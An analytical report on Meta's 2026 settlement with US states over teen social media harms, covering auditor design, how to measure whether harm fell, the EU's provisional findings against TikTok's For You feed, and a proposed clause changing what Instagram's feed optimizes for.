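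Meta's figures on time spent may be too low. *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a judge ordered Meta in February to provide updated figures, after the states argued that the company had skewed the earlier ones downward. An auditor should repeat the calculation with the updated figures for both apps.

The limit changes Meta's incentives slightly. Once a teen has used the two hours, a more gripping feed earns the company nothing more from that teen that day. But a more gripping feed still earns more from everyone below the limit, and Meta could show more ads per minute. An auditor should watch the number of ads, the time teens spend on videos friends send by direct message, and teens' use of Threads, Meta's text-based app.

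Teens can also use other apps. A teen who spends two hours a day on Meta's apps and the average of about 108 minutes on TikTok is still on social media for nearly four hours a day.

### What the auditor checks

California describes an auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" who reports regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general. This direct contact is valuable because it prevents Meta from deciding which problems the states hear about. Scientific American reports that the states will also monitor compliance and that a new foundation will study teenagers' wellbeing online.

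California's announcement leaves out who chooses and pays the auditor. Under the EU's rules, the platform does both. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty over its defeat device in 2017, it had to accept an independent monitor for three years, and the US Justice Department had the final say on the choice of monitor. The safest arrangement for the Meta settlement would be for the states to choose the auditor, Meta to pay, and the judge to approve any dismissal of the auditor or cut to the audit budget.

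California describes the auditor's task as overseeing compliance, which an auditor can do perfectly without finding out whether teens are better off.

| Term | Has Meta complied? | Did the harm fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour limit | Does the feed stop at 120 minutes across both apps and all accounts? | Did total use across all apps fall, and did teens feel more in control of it? |
| Night block | Does the feed close at midnight? | Did teens sleep longer on school nights? |
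| Report deadline | Did 90% of reports get a response within six hours? | Did the bullying or unwanted contact stop? |
| Hidden likes | Are like counts gone from teens' screens? | Do teens compare themselves with others less? |
| Optional feed | Can a teen find the setting, and does it stay on? | How many use it, and do they see fewer harmful posts? |

The report deadline is the easiest of these to satisfy without helping anyone. Meta could answer the simplest 90% of reports quickly and leave the most serious cases in the other 10%. It could also reject every report on time. The auditor should take a random sample of reports, weighted toward threats and sexual approaches, and ask the teens who sent them what happened next.

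Sleep may be the best outcome to measure, because the night block acts directly on a cause of lost sleep and applies to teens automatically. A third of late-night sessions began with a notification. Muting notifications should prevent those sessions, and the block covers the rest. However, a teen can still stay up on TikTok, or scroll on Instagram until 11:59.

Florida and New Mexico, which are not participating in the settlement, may offer a comparison group, since Meta says it will apply the terms in participating states and territories. Suppose teens' sleep on school nights rises from 7.0 to 7.3 hours in the participating states, and from 7.0 to 7.1 hours in Florida and New Mexico. The estimated effect is then 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. The comparison would be rough because New Mexico has its own judgment against Meta, Florida has its own law on children's accounts, and Meta may use the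 same settings everywhere. If Meta introduces the limits gradually, it could get much better evidence by choosing at random which teens get them first.

### A provisional verdict

By the rule above, the settlement belongs in the top right cell for now, because the announced terms leave the target unchanged and nobody has yet shown that the harm fell. The lack of evidence on harm reflects timing, since California said in August that the changes would take effect within months. Good data on sleep could move the settlement into the top left cell within a year or two.

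Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the settlement would make social media "less dangerous for our kids". James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, focused on what it meant for other companies: "build child safety in, or courts and legislatures will make you." Both could be right even if Instagram's feed still optimizes for engagement.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, made the objection closest to this report's question. Its *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) credits years of pressure from families and attorneys general but says more is needed to address "abusive underlying data practices". A personalized feed depends on those practices. In *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) replies to this kind of criticism in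 general terms, saying that a settlement is a compromise and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with one.

The settlement's new time limit and night block address Arturo Béjar's criticism of the opt-in break reminder, because they are on by default and teens can't dismiss them on their own. Fairplay's tests are a reason to doubt that everything will work as described. Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook researcher now at the University of Southern California, argued in a 2022 essay, *Content Moderation Is a Dead End*, that platforms should fix the designs that reward harmful posts instead of moderating the posts. The settlement doesn't meet that standard, because it deals with how long teens use the product but not with what its ranking rewards.

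The settlement also leaves open thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts. Schrager of the Daily Journal reports that the next test trial in the federal litigation is due in February 2027. The Alabama Attorney General's Office said in August that the state's own trial against TikTok was set for September (*Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc*, 2026). Such cases are the main pressure on TikTok and YouTube to accept Meta's terms.

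### The European Commission and TikTok's feed

European regulators have gone further toward addressing what a product optimizes for. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalized recommendations made the app addictive. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Commission's concern that a constant supply of new videos puts people into "autopilot mode". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that findings on the protection of minors followed in July.

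On November 6 the European Commission addressed the ranking itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announces a provisional finding on "rabbit holes", in which a person who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Isola explains that, under the Digital Services Act, the Commission faulted TikTok for not properly assessing this risk and not taking effective measures against it.

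The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to recommend videos, give more weight to users' explicit preferences and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also concluded that existing measures such as the "not interested" button don't reduce how often TikTok recommends harmful content. An official said the case was "addressing a business model". Officials believe this is the first enforcement action of its kind in the world (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

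These demands would change the ranking formula, but they might not much change what the product optimizes for. The formula would still count likes, comments and shares, which favor videos that hold attention, and the "more weight" given to explicit preferences could be too little to change the order of videos. To check, the Commission would need a reranking test with a numerical threshold, and test accounts that linger on sad videos while tapping "not interested".

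TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see. The findings aren't final, and the company can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue. Stokel-Walker applies that to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for $186 billion in revenue in 2025, so the fine could reach about $11 billion. That is close to the amount Meta is certain to pay US states, though Meta has ten years to pay.

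TikTok has accepted a binding remedy from the Commission before. In August 2024 it permanently withdrew a program in the EU that gave people points for watching and liking videos. The program was new and small, and withdrawing it removed one reward for engagement without changing how TikTok ranks the feed. Changing the For You feed would cost TikTok far more, so it will probably fight harder.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, supports the case but wants binding rules for all platforms instead of fixes for one. Dittmer draws on Amnesty International research, which found that TikTok's feed can lead children who engage with videos about mental health toward depressive and suicidal content. A general rule would reduce the problem of users moving to a competitor, but it would take years and would need the same tests to be enforceable.

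### The redesign New Mexico didn't get

New Mexico asked a US court to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms. A jury imposed a $375 million civil penalty on the company in March 2026. On August 6, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to put another $567 million into a five-year fund to reduce the harm. He refused to order the redesign, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*.

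If the judgment stands, New Mexico will get $942 million, or about $450 for each of its 2.1 million residents, while California's share of the settlement comes to between $38 and $54 per resident. Neither state got a new ranking formula, so going to trial doesn't appear to be a reliable way to get one.

A fund can pay for counselors and school programs, which may help children who have already been harmed. But it doesn't change the feed, which can go on harming other children. The New Mexico Department of Justice is asking state legislators for a social media safety law that includes age verification, so that protection doesn't depend on a court order alone.

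### What a clause on the target would require

Suppose the states had also wanted to change what Instagram's feed optimizes for. In plain words, a clause for users under 18 might read:

1. Meta may not launch a change because it raises teens' time or number of visits, and may not reject a safety fix because it lowers them. A sudden drop may prompt a check for broken software.
2. Meta must rank posts mainly by what teens say they value, in surveys and settings. Removing those signals must change the order of posts more than removing all the engagement signals does.
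3. The new ranking may keep no more than a quarter of the old ranking's pull toward viewing time.
4. Meta must keep the old formula and its viewing-time model, and give the auditor a random sample of sessions and every launch decision.
5. If the agreed measure of harm hasn't improved after two years, the parties must revise the clause, even if Meta has followed it.

The third item uses the comparison with random order from the section on ranking formulas. To pass in that example, the new formula's top posts could average at most 25 seconds of predicted viewing. The company's hypothetical reform averaged 37 seconds, so it would fail.

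Meta could object that the First Amendment protects its ranking of posts as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to favor as expressive, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. The second item is the most exposed to this objection because it dictates how Meta chooses posts. The first has a better chance of surviving it because it regulates Meta's reasons for launching a change and leaves the choice of posts to the company.

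Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for publishing other people's content, is another obstacle. In November 2023 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that it barred private plaintiffs' product-defect claims over algorithms that promote addictive engagement. The ruling also barred claims over the lack of default time limits and late-night blocks, yet Meta accepted both measures in the settlement. A company can agree to more than a court could impose after a trial. The states could therefore have asked for a target clause, but Meta would presumably have wanted something in return, such as a smaller payment or more permitted hours of use per day.

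US courts also require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. An order to "promote wellbeing" would be too vague, so the clause uses measurements. Meta could game these, though, and would have a strong incentive to train its survey model on behavior that closely tracks viewing time. The fourth item lets the auditor check for this, and the fifth matters if the check fails.

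The strongest practical objection is that a different target may not help. Few teens answer surveys, and those who do may say they value the diet videos that are making them ill. A feed that learns less from behavior could also be duller, and teens might leave for TikTok. These are good reasons to test the clause on a random group before applying it to everyone, and to keep the night block and the time limit in the meantime.

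If the states could have won only one of the five items, the first would have been the best choice. It doesn't require agreement on what a good feed looks like, and an auditor can check it by reading launch reviews. It would also apply to products Meta hasn't invented yet, unlike the settlement's list of features.
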